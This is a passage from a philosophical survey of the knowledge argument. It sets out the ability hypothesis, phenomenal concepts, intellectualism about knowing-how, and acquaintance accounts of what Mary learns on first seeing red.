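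Conee thought that Lewis could avoid this objection because Martha cannot remember seeing cherry red. Raymont replied with a dilemma. If knowing what an experience is like requires all three of Lewis's abilities, nobody can know what a colour is like on first seeing it. If any one of them is enough, Martha knows what cherry red is like before she has pictured it. Requiring only the abilities to imagine and recognise does not help, since Raymont thinks that Sally could do both with the missing mauve.

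Lewis could accept that Martha knows what cherry red is like. If asked, she would picture it within a second, and people often count as knowing things they can work out that quickly. Most adults know that 4,006 is even, though few have ever considered it. But they don't know what 4,006 times 17 is until they work it out, even if they are able to. It isn't obvious which of these cases Martha's resembles more.

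Raymont's story about Ed is harder for Lewis. A neurophysiologist changes Ed's brain so that he can imagine aquamarine, which he has never seen. Later, while choosing wallpaper, Ed imagines various colours and settles on aquamarine. Raymont thinks that Ed did not know what aquamarine was like until he imagined it. Lewis has to say that Ed knew as soon as he woke from the operation, just as Lewis would say that Ruth knew what Vegemite was like as soon as a surgeon gave her the ability to imagine it. A defender could require people to have used the ability at least once, but this raises the question of what Ed finds out by using it, and it is awkward to say that he finds out nothing.

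### Imagining correctly

Kind argues instead that Mary does not gain the ability to imagine seeing red, because she already had it in her room. People often imagine things they have never encountered, and they often get them wrong. A pregnant woman may imagine her baby with much less hair than he turns out to have, but she has still imagined *him*. Similarly, Mary could try to imagine seeing red while in her room, and although she would almost certainly do it badly, she would still be imagining it.

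The obvious repair is that Mary gains the ability to imagine red *correctly*. Hugh Mellor, who accepted an ability account although he rejected physicalism, proposed that people imagine an experience correctly when imagining it that way makes them recognise it when they have it. Kind doubts that any such proposal can set the right standard of correctness. Mark Haddon, who is not autistic, wrote a novel whose narrator seems to be, and reviewers praised how well he had imagined the boy's mind. A strict standard will exclude successes like his, while a lenient one may imply that Mary can imagine red correctly before she has seen it, since she knows everything physical about colour vision. Counting an imagining as correct when it fits the person's knowledge of what the experience is like would make the account circular.

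Cath has a better answer. He thinks that someone who accurately imagines the taste of Vegemite is in a state that shares some of the felt qualities of tasting it, and that the accuracy depends partly on how many it shares. This account doesn't use the concept of knowledge, so it is not circular. It also makes accuracy a matter of degree, which greatly weakens Kind's dilemma, because Haddon can then have a partial grasp of autism while Mary has little or no grasp of red. But the account assumes that there are felt qualities, and a materialist who adopts it still has to explain what they are.

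### The blind man and the cube

Raymont also argues that people can have the ability to recognise an experience without knowing what it is like. He uses a question that the Irish scientist William Molyneux put to John Locke in 1688. If a man who has been blind from birth can tell a cube from a sphere by touch, and then gains his sight, can he tell which is which just by looking? If he can, Raymont argues, he already had the ability to recognise the sight of a cube while he was blind, even though he did not know what it was like to see one.

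The evidence from real patients is mixed. S.B., who gained his sight late in life, could tell the time from a clock and could read capital letters without training because he had learned their shapes from wooden blocks at a school for the blind. But he was not blind from birth, and probably had some pattern vision until he was ten months old. Oliver Sacks described another patient, Virgil, who lost his sight in childhood. When surgeons restored it, he could pick out capital letters but not squares or circles.

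Janet Levin objected that someone like Al might work out the answer by comparing what he sees with what he remembers feeling. In response, Raymont cited a 1979 experiment in which Andrew Meltzoff and Richard Borton gave 29-day-old infants a pacifier to suck without letting them see it. Half the infants had a smooth, round one and half had one with small rubber nubs. When shown both kinds afterwards, the infants tended to look longer at the kind they had sucked. Babies of that age presumably do not make conscious comparisons, so Raymont concluded that they recognised a new visual experience directly.

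Zakeri and Ghasemi accept the experiment but interpret it differently. They cite Meltzoff's view that infants register shape in a form not tied to any one sense, and a 1994 study in which Kaye and Bower found similar matching in babies 12 hours old. On their account, Al experiences the same quality when he sees a cube as when he felt one, and he recognises it because he already knows what it is like.

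If this defence works, a man who has never seen anything knows what it is like to see a cube, which hardly anyone would say. An infant's brain may well store shape in a code common to sight and touch, but it does not follow that seeing a cube feels like touching one. Zakeri and Ghasemi themselves say that the two experiences have different qualities.

Raymont's own discussion contains a simpler reply. Some people with damage to the visual system have "blindsight", which means they can pick up information about objects in front of them without consciously seeing anything. Other critics had used these patients against the ability hypothesis, and Raymont dismissed their objection because recognising an *object* is different from recognising an *experience* of it. The same distinction applies to the Molyneux cases. The infants' behaviour shows only that they recognised a shape. S.B. recognised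 letters, but nothing in his case shows that he recognised how it felt to see them. Since Lewis's ability concerns experiences, these cases are weak evidence against his hypothesis, although he would still have to say what recognising an experience involves beyond recognising what it is an experience of.

### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

Even if knowing what it is like goes with having certain abilities, it doesn't follow that Mary learns no fact. In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson attacked the distinction between knowing how and knowing that, which Lewis had taken from Ryle. Someone who knows where to find a dollar knows a fact of the form "such and such is a place to find a dollar". "Mary knows how to ride a bicycle" has the same grammatical structure, so they concluded that it also reports knowledge of a fact. On their account, Mary knows how to ride a bicycle if there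 is some way *w* such that she knows that *w* is a way for her to ride one. Since a spectator could know that much by pointing at a cyclist, they added that Mary must think of *w* under a "practical mode of presentation", which is roughly the way riders think of it when they ride.

If knowing-how is a kind of knowing-that, Mary learns a fact when she learns how to imagine red, namely that a certain method *w* is a way for her to imagine it. Lewis's slogan, that knowing what an experience is like is knowing-how and not knowing-that, would then contradict itself.

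Defenders could drop the claim about knowing how and say only that Mary gains abilities, as Nanay does. Stanley and Williamson reply that imagining red is something people do intentionally, and that nobody can do a thing intentionally without knowing how to do it. Cath (2008), in *A Practical Guide to Intellectualism*, adds another objection. Everybody feels that Mary learns something, and the ability hypothesis accounted for that feeling by saying that she learns *how* to do something. Saying only that she can now do new things no longer accounts for it. A person may also know how to do something without being able to do it. Stanley and Williamson give the example of a master pianist who loses both arms in a car accident and, they think, still knows how to play.

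Cath prefers to accept Stanley and Williamson's theory and restate the hypothesis inside it. He separates two things that defenders might mean when they say that Mary gains no new knowledge-that:

- She does not come to know any new proposition.
- She does not enter any new state of knowing a proposition.

Only the first is needed to answer Jackson. Stanley and Williamson allow that a person could know of a way of cycling from a complete physiological description of it, without knowing how to cycle. Mary could therefore have known in her room, from her textbooks, that *w* is a way for her to imagine red. After her release she knows the same proposition in a practical way, so she has learned how to do something without learning a new truth.

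This preserves the hypothesis as literally stated, but makes it a version of the view that Mary learns an old fact in a new way, which people usually treat as its rival. It therefore faces that view's main difficulty. David Chalmers and others hold that whenever people learn an old truth in a new way, they also learn some new truth. Lois Lane, for instance, may have known for years that Superman is afraid of kryptonite. When she discovers that Clark Kent is afraid of it, she also discovers that a reporter at her newspaper can fly.

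Cath answers with one of Lewis's own cases, in which two gods know every truth about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which god he is. If they found out, they would know more without knowing any more propositions. Chalmers accepts exceptions in which people learn who or where they are, so his principle does not hold in every case. This leaves open whether Mary's case is like that of the gods or that of Lois.

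Lewis might not have objected to this result. If Schwarz reads him correctly, Lewis denied only that Mary rules out any possible worlds, and thinking of an already known truth in a practical way doesn't rule any out. Lewis may not need this defence anyway, because Stanley and Williamson's theory is far from secure. Cath himself rejects it and offers three counterexamples in *Knowing How Without Knowing That*.

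### Conditionals and bicycles

Brian Loar drew attention to what people can do with their new knowledge. Having tasted Vegemite, Ruth can think that Vegemite tastes like *this*. She can also think that if marmalade tasted like *this*, nobody would put it in a cake. In the second thought, she uses the idea of the taste in a conditional without claiming that anything tastes that way, and she can draw conclusions with its help. An ability, such as the ability to ride a bicycle, can't be part of a conditional in this way, which suggests that she is thinking about the taste and not merely exercising a skill.

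Nemirow tried to explain away the impression that such thoughts report facts. Coleman found his explanation unconvincing, but judged that the two sides had reached a deadlock of opposed intuitions. Lewis could reply more simply, because he was willing to grant that Mary gains a new word in the language she thinks in. If Ruth has such a word for the taste of Vegemite, she can put it after "if" like any other. Loar's point then shows that people who taste Vegemite gain a concept as well as some abilities. It does not show that knowing the taste consists in having this concept, or that the conditional rules out any possibility that Ruth's reading had left open. But a defender who replies in this way has admitted that Ruth gains more than abilities.

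To break the deadlock, Coleman accepts for the sake of argument that Mary gains only abilities, similar to those of riding a bicycle or using chopsticks. But to answer Jackson, defenders of the ability hypothesis must also claim that people acquire such abilities without learning any fact, and Coleman thinks they have given no reason to believe this.

Nobody can learn to cycle from a book. Lewis and Nemirow say this is because abilities take practice, which is true but explains little. Coleman's explanation is that beginners do not yet know how it feels to topple or to be upright. They fall off until they can match these feelings to the bicycle's position, and then they can keep their eyes on the road. Even ear-wiggling, one of the standard comparisons, is like this when people do it well, because they practise in front of a mirror until they can feel their ears moving in circles.

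If Coleman is right, cyclists and ear-wigglers depend on the same kind of knowledge that Mary gains. We then cannot use them to show that Mary learns no fact, because we would first have to know whether learning how toppling feels is learning a fact. Coleman concludes that the ability hypothesis, even if true, does nothing to settle the dispute. In *Phenomenal Knowledge and Abilities*, part of an online discussion of his article, he explains that the ability depends on the knowledge, though he does not think the knowledge comes earlier in time.

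Zakeri and Ghasemi reply that people in the Molyneux cases have the relevant abilities but lack phenomenal knowledge. They are unlikely to mean this, because they argue in the rest of their article that nobody can recognise an experience without knowing what it is like.

A better reply is that a cyclist has to *feel* herself toppling but need not have any separate knowledge of what toppling is like. The feeling might only train her, as exposure to a pattern gives Lewis's machine a template. Coleman refuses to consider robots that ride bicycles because Mary is a conscious human being. That is reasonable, but the point about training applies to human beings too. His explanation works only if the cyclist learns something from the feeling, which is part of what Lewis disputed.

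Coleman also overstates his conclusion when he says that no effective reason remains for thinking that Mary learns no fact. Lewis's two arguments against phenomenal information do not depend on the comparison with everyday skills such as riding a bicycle, and they have to be assessed separately. Coleman does show that this comparison cannot replace them.

### Telling experiences apart

Nanay repairs the hypothesis by identifying knowing what an experience is like with a different ability, that of distinguishing having or imagining that experience from having or imagining any other. A person needs to be able to do this only when having the experience or only when imagining it. The late-blind can tell imagined red from imagined blue, and Conee's Mary can tell the tomato's colour from others while she looks at it. Mary can also tell red17 from red15 when both are in front of her. A week later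 she can no longer do this, but she also no longer knows what red17 is like.

Nanay thinks his account is also right about Martha. She can imagine cherry red as soon as she hears where it lies, but she cannot yet distinguish it from neighbouring shades such as rubine red. To do that, she would first have to picture it and probably compare it with other shades. He likens her to someone who doesn't yet speak Swahili but could take a course in it, and so has the ability to acquire the ability to speak it.

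Nanay holds that when Mary looks at a rose, she learns what it is like to see that particular shade, but not yet what it is like to see red. To know that, she would have to be able to tell red experiences in general from others, which takes more practice. He says the same about wine. Someone with an excellent palate who takes a first sip of Sonoma Valley Pinot Noir can tell that sip from any other drink, but does not yet know what Sonoma Valley Pinot Noir tastes like, because other bottles will taste slightly different. This is quite plausible for wine, and it is a useful caution for an advisor who has had one child or one bereavement and feels able to speak about parenthood or bereavement in general.

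Kind objects that imagination no longer explains anything in this account. Mary might produce the same mental images before and after her release, and Nanay would credit her with new knowledge only because she can now tell them apart. Kind also doubts that telling images apart has much to do with imagining correctly. A drawing may depict a sheep well without enabling anyone to pick that sheep out of the flock.

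The part of the account about actual experiences has a further problem. Someone can tell a red sample from a grey one, when both are in view, without having seen either colour before. Mary's eyes worked in her room, so it seems that she already had this ability and lacked only a red sample. Nanay might reply, as he does about Martha, that Mary had only the ability to acquire this ability. But Martha may need time and practice, whereas Mary would see the difference at a glance. If something about that glance gives Mary the ability, the obvious candidate is her new knowledge of what red is like. The knowledge would then explain the ability, which is the order of explanation that Coleman defends.

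Qiu draws a more cautious conclusion from the same materials, that being able to tell red from other colours is necessary but not sufficient for knowing what it is like to see red. She argues that someone who saw red but believed it was no different from black would not know what seeing red is like. She holds that Mary must also be acquainted with red.

### The version that survives

The most defensible form of the hypothesis does not require a fixed list of abilities. A person knows what an experience is like if she can accurately imagine it, recognise it when she has it again, or at least tell it from others while she is having it. How much of this she must be able to do depends on the purpose of the question. This version covers the late-blind, people with aphantasia, and Mary while she looks at her rose. Ed and Martha are still difficult cases. A defender must either insist that they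 know what the experience is like or require them to have used their ability at least once.

A hypothesis this loose cannot answer Jackson's argument by itself, because it leaves open whether Mary also learns a fact. To show that she doesn't, Lewis has to rely on his separate arguments against phenomenal information and on his claim that she could work out all other truths from the physical ones by reasoning alone. Dualists and most physicalists reject that claim.

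None of these objections counts against the weaker claim that people need Lewis's abilities to go on knowing an experience after it has ended. Conee allowed that this may be true, and Cath has developed it into an account of how people retain such knowledge. Tye and Alex Grzankowski say something similar. All of them can accept the claim while disagreeing about what the knowledge was to begin with. The claim implies that the colour-blind scientist lacks abilities that a sighted advisor has, but it leaves open whether he also lacks a fact.

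## Knowing what it is like as knowledge of a fact

Dualists and most physicalists agree that Mary learns a truth when she first sees red. They disagree about whether the fact that makes it true is new to her. On the *new-fact view*, which Jackson held in the 1980s, her lessons left this fact out, so physicalism is false. On the *old-fact view*, she already knew the fact and now thinks about it in a new way. Philosophers often compare her to someone who knows that Hesperus, the evening star, is a planet, but does not know that Phosphorus, the morning star, is one. Both names refer to Venus, so when this person learns that Phosphorus is a planet, a fact she already knew makes her new belief true.

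In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument*, Chalmers (2004) separates these views by distinguishing two gaps. There is an epistemic gap if nobody could work out the truths about experience from the physical truths by reasoning alone. There is an ontological gap if experience involves something non-physical. Lewis denied both gaps, people who hold the old-fact view accept only the epistemic gap, and people who hold the new-fact view accept both.

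### "Knows what it is like" and "knows where"

The grammatical argument for the answer condition is part of the case that Mary learns a truth. William Lycan made the argument more precise. He thought that people know where a thing is by knowing *that* it is at a certain place, and that, similarly, "Mary knows what it is like to see blue" means roughly that she knows *that* seeing blue is like Q, where Q names some felt quality. Stoljar, in *The Knowledge Argument and Two Interpretations of 'Knowing what it's like'*, agrees that "knows what it is like" belongs with "knows where" and "knows who", but thinks that in this context it means something closer to "knows how it feels".

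*The Semantics of 'What it's like' and the Nature of Consciousness* (Stoljar 2016) develops this into a theory that such sentences describe how an event affects someone. The person who takes part in the event is usually also the person it affects, but not always. Cath gives the example of a father who, describing what it is like for him when his son rides a bicycle, says it is nerve-wracking. When the woman with achromatopsia asks what it would be like to see colour, she presumably wants to know how it would affect *her*. A correct account of how colour affects people who have always seen it may not answer her question.

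"Knowing what it is like" can also mean knowing an experience rather than a fact. "Alice knows where the conference is" has a similar ambiguity, since it can mean that she knows that the conference is in Rio or that she knows Rio. Likewise, "what a toothache is like" stands for a question when people wonder about it and for the feeling when they hate it. Stoljar considers whether Jackson's argument depends on confusing these readings. If knowing what red is like means knowing an experience, Mary may lack this knowledge without being ignorant of any fact, just as someone can read everything about Rio and still not know Rio. If it means knowing some answer to a question, Mary already has one, because she can say that seeing red is more like seeing grey than like playing the piano.

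Stoljar does not think this is enough to defeat Jackson. We can imagine a Mary who is familiar with the experience of red and understands the possible answers, but does not know which is true. Marianna, who has seen colours only on abstract paintings and oddly coloured furniture, comes close to this. But Ball (2009) points out in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts* that Marianna is ignorant only because nobody lets her test the paint. If she knew what light each patch reflected, she could work out which experience was which. A case like hers therefore gives Jackson little support unless the person knows all the physical facts about her surroundings and still cannot work out the answer.

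Mary's remark that she always wondered what red was like, and now she knows, counts more heavily against the charge of confusion. The answer she has gained is obviously not the one about grey and pianos. Grzankowski and Tye, in *What Acquaintance Teaches*, show what a good answer requires by imagining a Mary who has worn black-and-white contact lenses since birth and has painted her own room. One day the lenses dissolve and she sees the colours. If the paint cans had the wrong labels, she might look at green and think that *this* is what it is like to see red. Her thought would be false, so she would not know what red is like. If she looked at red and formed no thought, she would not have an answer either. She needs a true thought that has the right connection to her experience.

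### Phenomenal concepts

Many physicalists think that the connection lies in phenomenal concepts, which Balog describes in *Phenomenal Concepts* (2009) as "the special, subjective concepts we apply to experience". The idea goes back at least to David Hume, who wrote that a blind man "can form no notion of colours". Ball's version is that, under normal circumstances, a human being can have a phenomenal concept only after having an experience of the relevant type. The qualification allows for people who get the concept through brain surgery or by imagining a missing shade of blue.

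If there are such concepts, the old-fact view can explain Mary's ignorance. In her room she knows that tomatoes cause experiences of red, but she thinks of those experiences using a concept she learned from textbooks. After her release she can also think of them using a phenomenal concept of red. This gives her a new thought, but the same physical fact makes both thoughts true.

But the comparison with Venus creates a problem for this view. People think of Venus as Hesperus through one property, its appearance in the evening, and as Phosphorus through another, its appearance in the morning. If Mary also thinks of red experiences through two properties, one physical and the other the way they feel, then dualists can say that physics leaves out the feel. Lois Lane likewise could not learn an old truth in a new way without also learning a new truth. Howell, in *The Knowledge Argument and the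 Implications of Phenomenal Knowledge*, calls the general principle "Disguise Depends upon Ignorance", and allows an exception for people who have made a mistake in reasoning. Mary reasons perfectly and knows every physical fact, so if the principle holds for her, she was ignorant of a non-physical fact.

Brian Loar tried to avoid this difficulty by arguing that phenomenal concepts refer to experiences directly, with no further property in between. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, to have the phenomenal concept of blueness is to be able to recognise experiences of blueness while having them. The concept refers to whatever property triggers this recognition, which a physicalist will take to be a property of the brain. People can recognise experiences of blueness without knowing what sort of property they are recognising, so they can have both the phenomenal concept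 and the brain scientist's concept without realising that the two refer to the same thing. Like Lewis, Loar gave recognition a central place, but he thought that someone who can recognise an experience thereby has a concept of it and so can form beliefs about it.

Polcyn, in *Brian Loar on Physicalism and Phenomenal Concepts*, objects that Loar never explains why the phenomenal and physical concepts should refer to the same thing. Joseph Levine doubts that triggering captures how an experience is present to someone thinking about it, since a thermostat's switch also responds directly to heat, and heat is not present to it in that way. Papineau, in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, objects that if a concept refers to whatever its owner would recognise as falling under it, she can never misrecognise anything. Suppose Ruth, who has tasted Vegemite, takes the taste of Marmite for the taste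 of Vegemite. She seems to have made a mistake, but on Loar's account her concept might cover both tastes.

### Concepts that contain the experience

Papineau had proposed a different account in a 2002 book, in which phenomenal concepts work like quotation marks. To write that "cat" has three letters, people put the word itself between quotation marks. Similarly, Papineau thought, phenomenal concepts have the form "the experience: —", and the thinker fills the gap with a current experience or an imagined copy of one. This would explain why the experience seems so close to the thought about it. It would also explain Mary's trouble in her room, since she had nothing to put in the gap. Balog defends a more elaborate version of this quotational account.

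Papineau himself has given up this account. He asks where people get the general concept of experience that appears in "the experience: —". They cannot get it by noticing what red experiences, smells and so on have in common, because on this account they need the general concept before they can think about any of these phenomenally. If they get it from everyday psychology, which treats experiences as causes of behaviour, saying that an experience has no effects would be a contradiction. But Jackson's epiphenomenalism does not seem contradictory, though it may well be false.

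Papineau also wanted to answer an objection from Tim Crane and Scott Sturgeon. A week after her release, Mary might correctly think, "I am not now having *that* experience, or imagining it." On the quotational account this thought could not be true, because she would have to have or imagine the experience to think about it.

Papineau compares phenomenal concepts to the concepts people use for things they perceive. When someone watches a bird in the garden, her brain stores a sensory template, which becomes active again when she later sees or imagines the bird. She can use the same template to think about that particular bird, its species, or the experience of seeing it. According to Papineau, which of these she is thinking about depends on the sort of information she attaches to the template. She is thinking of the particular bird if she attaches the fact that it has a missing claw, of the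 species if she attaches the fact that it eats seeds, and of the experience if she attaches the fact that it disappears when she shuts her eyes and goes fuzzy when she is tired.

People can also copy the information they have filed about an experience into a store that has no sensory template, and then think about the experience without reliving it. Papineau says this is how Mary can think that she isn't having or imagining an experience of red. It may also be how Montero can think about her labour pains even though she cannot remember what they felt like. Papineau is willing to call such a concept phenomenal, because nobody could have formed it without the experience, but he does not object if others refuse. If he is right, someone might have a phenomenal concept of an experience and no longer know what the experience is like, at least in Montero's demanding sense.

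On this account, Mary needs to see red for much the same reason that Lewis's pattern-recognising machine needed to encounter a pattern. Humans are born with few sensory templates and get one for red only after something red has stimulated their visual system. Papineau accepts that this is just how humans happen to be. Other creatures could have all their templates from the start, and a Mary of that species would know what red was like before she left her room.

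Howell summarises a dilemma that Chalmers has raised for every account of this kind. Let C be whatever physicalists take to be special about our phenomenal concepts. If nobody could deduce C from the physical truths, then physics does not explain C, and physicalists have replaced one mystery with another. But if people could deduce it, Mary could know all about C in her room, so C does not seem to explain what she gains by leaving. Papineau answers that Mary gains something by *being* in the condition that C describes, which she could previously only study. This answer is good as far as it goes, since someone can know everything about templates without having one.

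Appealing to phenomenal concepts does not remove the epistemic gap, though. If a surgeon gave Mary the phenomenal concept of red, she still could not deduce from her neuroscience that a certain brain state feels like *that*. Physicalists therefore have to add that phenomenal concepts are isolated from scientific ones, so that no reasoning leads from one to the other. Howell regards this as a real concession, because even if physicalism is true, people would then lack the kind of understanding of experience that knowing about molecules gives them of a lake.

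### Are any concepts closed to people without the experience?

In 2009 Ball and Tye both argued that no concept requires experience in this way, though Tye had previously used phenomenal concepts to defend physicalism. Their argument draws on *social externalism*, the view that a person's concepts depend partly on her community. Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell a beech from an elm, but he could still believe that there were elms in the park. Tyler Burge imagined a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, and who accepts that he was wrong when his doctor tells him that arthritis occurs only in joints. His accepting the correction makes sense only if he was thinking about arthritis all along. He had the concept despite his mistake because he used the word as a member of a community that includes doctors, and he was ready to defer to them.

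Ball thinks that Mary has the concept of red experiences in the same way. In her room she believes that ripe tomatoes cause experiences of red, and so do people outside. If her concept of these experiences differs from theirs, they do not share this belief, unless people outside have two beliefs about tomatoes and fail to notice. Acquiring a new concept on her release would also lead Mary to some strange discoveries. For example, she has always known that what it is like to see red is not a number, but she would have to learn this again, and it would hardly surprise her.

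Ball also argues against the comparison with Venus. Suppose a man has the concept of Hesperus but not that of Phosphorus, and wonders whether Hesperus is bright. If he later acquires the concept of Phosphorus and learns that Phosphorus is bright, he cannot truly say, "I used to wonder whether Phosphorus is bright, but now I know," because he never wondered that. But Mary can truly say that she used to wonder what it is like to see red, so she seems to have already had the concept she now uses in her answer.

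One could reply that Mary only borrowed the concept from other people. Ball therefore imagines Lonely Mary, who has done all her science alone and has no community to defer to. She can still decide that "Q" will stand for whatever it is like to be in brain state R. Similarly, someone living in isolation could introduce a word for the stuff made of H2O molecules without knowing what water looks like.

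Alter accepts that Mary has the concept of red in her room but says that she has not mastered it. In his view, she makes progress on her release because she then masters it, which requires experience. Ball answers that shallow understanding does not normally prevent people from knowing things. The man with the sore thigh can learn from his doctor that arthritis is a disease of the joints. Likewise, if Mary can understand the sentence that expresses her later discovery, someone she trusts should be able to tell her that it is true. In a later paper, *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery*, Ball argues that no appeal to mastery could save phenomenal concepts.

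Ball concludes that physicalists should welcome the loss of phenomenal concepts, because he thinks Jackson's argument also depends on them. Howell doubts that this would change the outcome of the debate. People who stop deferring to others about a concept and master it seem to do so by learning some fact, so Jackson could base his argument on that learning instead.

The two sides disagree less about Mary than they seem to. Ball grants that while Mary is in her room, her *conception* of red, meaning the beliefs, images and memories that go with the concept, is poor. If Ball is right, the colour-blind scientist can understand what a patient says about red, believe it, and pass it on, even though he has no such images or memories. Ball leaves open what kind of knowledge, if any, the scientist is missing. Grzankowski and Tye agree with Ball that there is no thought Mary cannot have, but they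 hold that she knows what it is like to see red only if her reason for believing that *this* is an experience of red is that she is acquainted with red. If so, two people could have the same true thought, and only one of them would know what red is like.

### Cath's downstream intellectualism

These accounts require more than knowledge of a correct answer, and Cath thinks they need to explain why. People can know most facts about a thing without encountering it, so a special rule for facts about experience looks ad hoc. Cath uses *downstream intellectualism* to try to show that the rule is not special. *Intellectualism* here is the view that knowing what an experience is like is a kind of factual knowledge.

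Cath begins with why people care who knows what. Edward Craig thought that we use the concept of knowledge to pick out reliable informants. Katherine Hawley pointed out that we are often clients instead. Someone with a leaking tap looks for a person who knows how to fix it because she wants it fixed, and she may have no interest in learning how. People assessing an informant look at where his beliefs came from, such as whether he has good evidence. Cath calls a true belief with the right sort of origin *upstream* knowledge. Clients care more about what a belief enables a person to do, and Cath calls a true belief that gives the believer the relevant abilities *downstream* knowledge.

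He gives an example, unrelated to felt experience, to show that "knows where" can also require more than a correct answer. James correctly believes that a certain Melbourne bookshop is on Flinders Street, but he knows almost nothing else about the city centre and could not find the shop. Someone lost there with James might well tell him, "You don't know where the bookshop is."

Suppose a head chef needs someone to run her kitchen while she is on holiday. She wants a deputy who knows what a dish with too much salt tastes like, can imagine how it would taste with more umami, and can recognise when his version matches hers. A candidate who has only read accurate descriptions of these tastes would be unsuitable. Similarly, someone who reads an astronaut's autobiography may learn that walking on the moon feels the way the book describes, but she still won't be able to imagine or recognise the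 feeling reliably.

On Cath's account, people know what an experience is like when they have a true belief about how it feels and the way they hold that belief gives them something like Lewis's abilities. They can imagine and recognise the feeling itself, usually remember it, and judge as they do so that *this* is how it feels. Imagining the feeling itself is different from imagining that something is true of it. Anyone can imagine that Dutch liquorice is very salty without calling its taste to mind.

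Cath can then explain, much as Lewis did, why having an experience seems necessary for knowing what it is like. Having the experience is usually the best way to get these abilities, so people assume that anyone who knows what it is like has had it. In principle, though, a surgeon could supply the abilities instead. Cath also thinks that people can partly know what it is like to have experiences they have never had.

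Cath supports the account with a case about luck. Someone tells Mary that a cupboard in her room contains thousands of envelopes with red paper inside. All but one actually contain green paper, but she happens to open the one with red paper and believes, correctly, that this is how it feels to see red. Philosophers usually deny that a belief true by luck counts as knowledge. But if you needed someone to fetch the red tube from a box of unlabelled paints, you would probably say that Mary knew what red was like. Cath's verdict is plausible, but it doesn't favour him over Lewis, who could say that Mary has the abilities however she got them. The better reasons for including a belief are that Mary seems to have answered her question, and that Ruth can use what she has learned in reasoning about marmalade.

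### What remains open without the experience

Cath's account is compatible with both the new-fact and the old-fact view, and he did not design it as a reply to Jackson. The two views differ most clearly over Ruth and the two physically identical possibilities, V1 and V2. On the new-fact view, both stay open until she tastes Vegemite. On the old-fact view, only one of them was ever possible, though both may still seem possible even after she has tasted it. Papineau thinks that nearly everyone, including people who have never heard of Mary, feels that mind and brain must be distinct, and that this feeling is no evidence that they are.

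Suppose the colour-blind scientist knew every physical fact about his client. On the new-fact view, those facts would still fit more than one way that red might look to her. If the value of seeing red depends on how it looks, the facts might also leave open how good seeing red would be for her. A sighted advisor would be better off, but he would have to assume that red looks to her roughly as it looks to him, because his own experience does not show how it looks to her. On the old-fact view, the physical facts would settle how red looks to her, and the scientist would lack only a way of thinking about it that people who have seen red normally have. This would make his advice worse only if he needed to think of the experience in that way to judge how good it would be for her.

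## Knowing what it is like as acquaintance

In 1994 Earl Conee proposed that when Mary first sees red, she becomes acquainted with a property of the experience itself, rather than learning a fact or gaining an ability. Similarly, someone who has read every guidebook to London gets to know the city by going there. If Conee is right, the colour-blind scientist may know every truth about colour and have all the skills an advisor could want without being acquainted with colour.

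### Russell's knowledge of things

The idea of knowledge by acquaintance comes from Bertrand Russell, who in 1911 and 1912 distinguished knowledge of truths from knowledge of things. He thought that people know some things only by description, as whatever fits "the mayor" or "the actor in that film", which requires knowing some truths, such as what a mayor is. They know other things by acquaintance, by being directly aware of them "without the intermediary of any process of inference or any knowledge of truths".

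Russell thought that people are acquainted with the colours they see, but not with a table or a mayor. His reason was that he could doubt whether there was a table in front of him, but not that he was presented with a certain colour. He thought that he knew this colour "perfectly and completely" just by seeing it. Learning that it was crimson would give him more truths about it, but he would not know the colour itself any better. Russell called the colour a "sense datum", meaning something directly presented to him. According to Duncan (2021), in *Acquaintance*, most philosophers now reject sense data, and many of those who still believe in acquaintance say that people are acquainted with their own experiences.

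Giustina's *Introspective Knowledge by Acquaintance* explains that the phrase "knowledge by acquaintance" is ambiguous. It can mean knowledge that direct awareness produces, such as a woman's belief that she is in pain, which she holds because she feels the pain. Most philosophers now use it this way, but Russell thought the awareness itself was knowledge, whether or not the person then formed a belief.

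### Conee's answer to Jackson

Conee followed Russell and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that to know something by acquaintance is to be aware of it as directly as a person can be, and that "experiencing a quality is the most direct way to apprehend a quality". Suppose that the way red looks to people is a physical property, Q, of their experiences. In her room, Mary can learn every truth about Q, including who has experiences with Q and when. But she has never had such an experience, so she is not acquainted with Q. When she sees a tomato, she becomes acquainted with Q without learning any new truth, so her new knowledge does not refute physicalism.

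Conee's answer also fits his own example of a Mary who cannot visualise anything, since she can be aware of red without being able to imagine it. But Torin Alter objects that Mary's acquaintance with Q puts her in a position to learn a new truth, namely that other people's experiences have Q. Conee would have to reply that she already knew this truth, which brings back the dispute between the new-fact and old-fact views.

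Brie Gertler asks why having an experience should be the most direct way of knowing it, when nobody has to have a kidney stone to know its shape as well as anyone can. She thinks that dualists can explain why experiences are different and that physicalists cannot. A physicalist might borrow Balog's idea that the brain states involved in being aware of a pain are the same ones that make up the pain. This would explain why nobody else can be aware of the pain in the way its owner is, but not why being aware of a brain state in this way shows a person how pain feels. Livingston, in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Problem of Acquaintance*, thinks it very plausible that acquaintance exists but says that there is "as yet, no good account of it".

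The comparison with a city only partly works. As Grzankowski and Tye point out, nobody gets to know London by glimpsing it from a plane, or even by sitting in Trafalgar Square for a month. But one whiff of skunk is enough to know the smell, because a simple quality has no further parts to discover. Many experiences that people want advice about are more like London. Giustina notes that the end of a relationship is a long process made up of many feelings, thoughts and desires. Similarly, someone who has looked after a baby for a week is acquainted with several of the feelings involved in parenthood, but hardly with parenthood as a whole.

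### Tye and the need for an answer

Michael Tye has changed his mind about Mary more than once. In 2000 he held that one can know what an experience is like either by having it and knowing through introspection that it is *this* one, or by having Lewis's abilities. In 2009, having given up phenomenal concepts, he turned to acquaintance. He and Grzankowski later described his 2009 view as "mixed", with acquaintance as only one part of Mary's progress.

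In their joint paper, Grzankowski and Tye accept that acquaintance is a kind of knowledge distinct from knowledge of truths, but deny that it is enough for knowing what an experience is like. A person must also know a true and appropriate answer to the question "What is it like?" But since they agree with Ball that no thought was unavailable to Mary in her room, they need to explain why she couldn't know such an answer there. They propose that the same answer can be appropriate or not, depending on her reason for believing it.

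Suppose Mary sees a red rose and thinks that the experience is amazing, while a machine records her brain and a camera films her. Someone then fits her with colour-blocking lenses and erases her memory of the rose. Later she watches the recording, which she takes for a video call from a friend, hears that "this experience is amazing", and repeats it while pointing at the screen. She has the same true thought about the same experience both times, but she knows what it is like only the first time. Her reason for the thought is her acquaintance with red the first time and what she has heard the second time.

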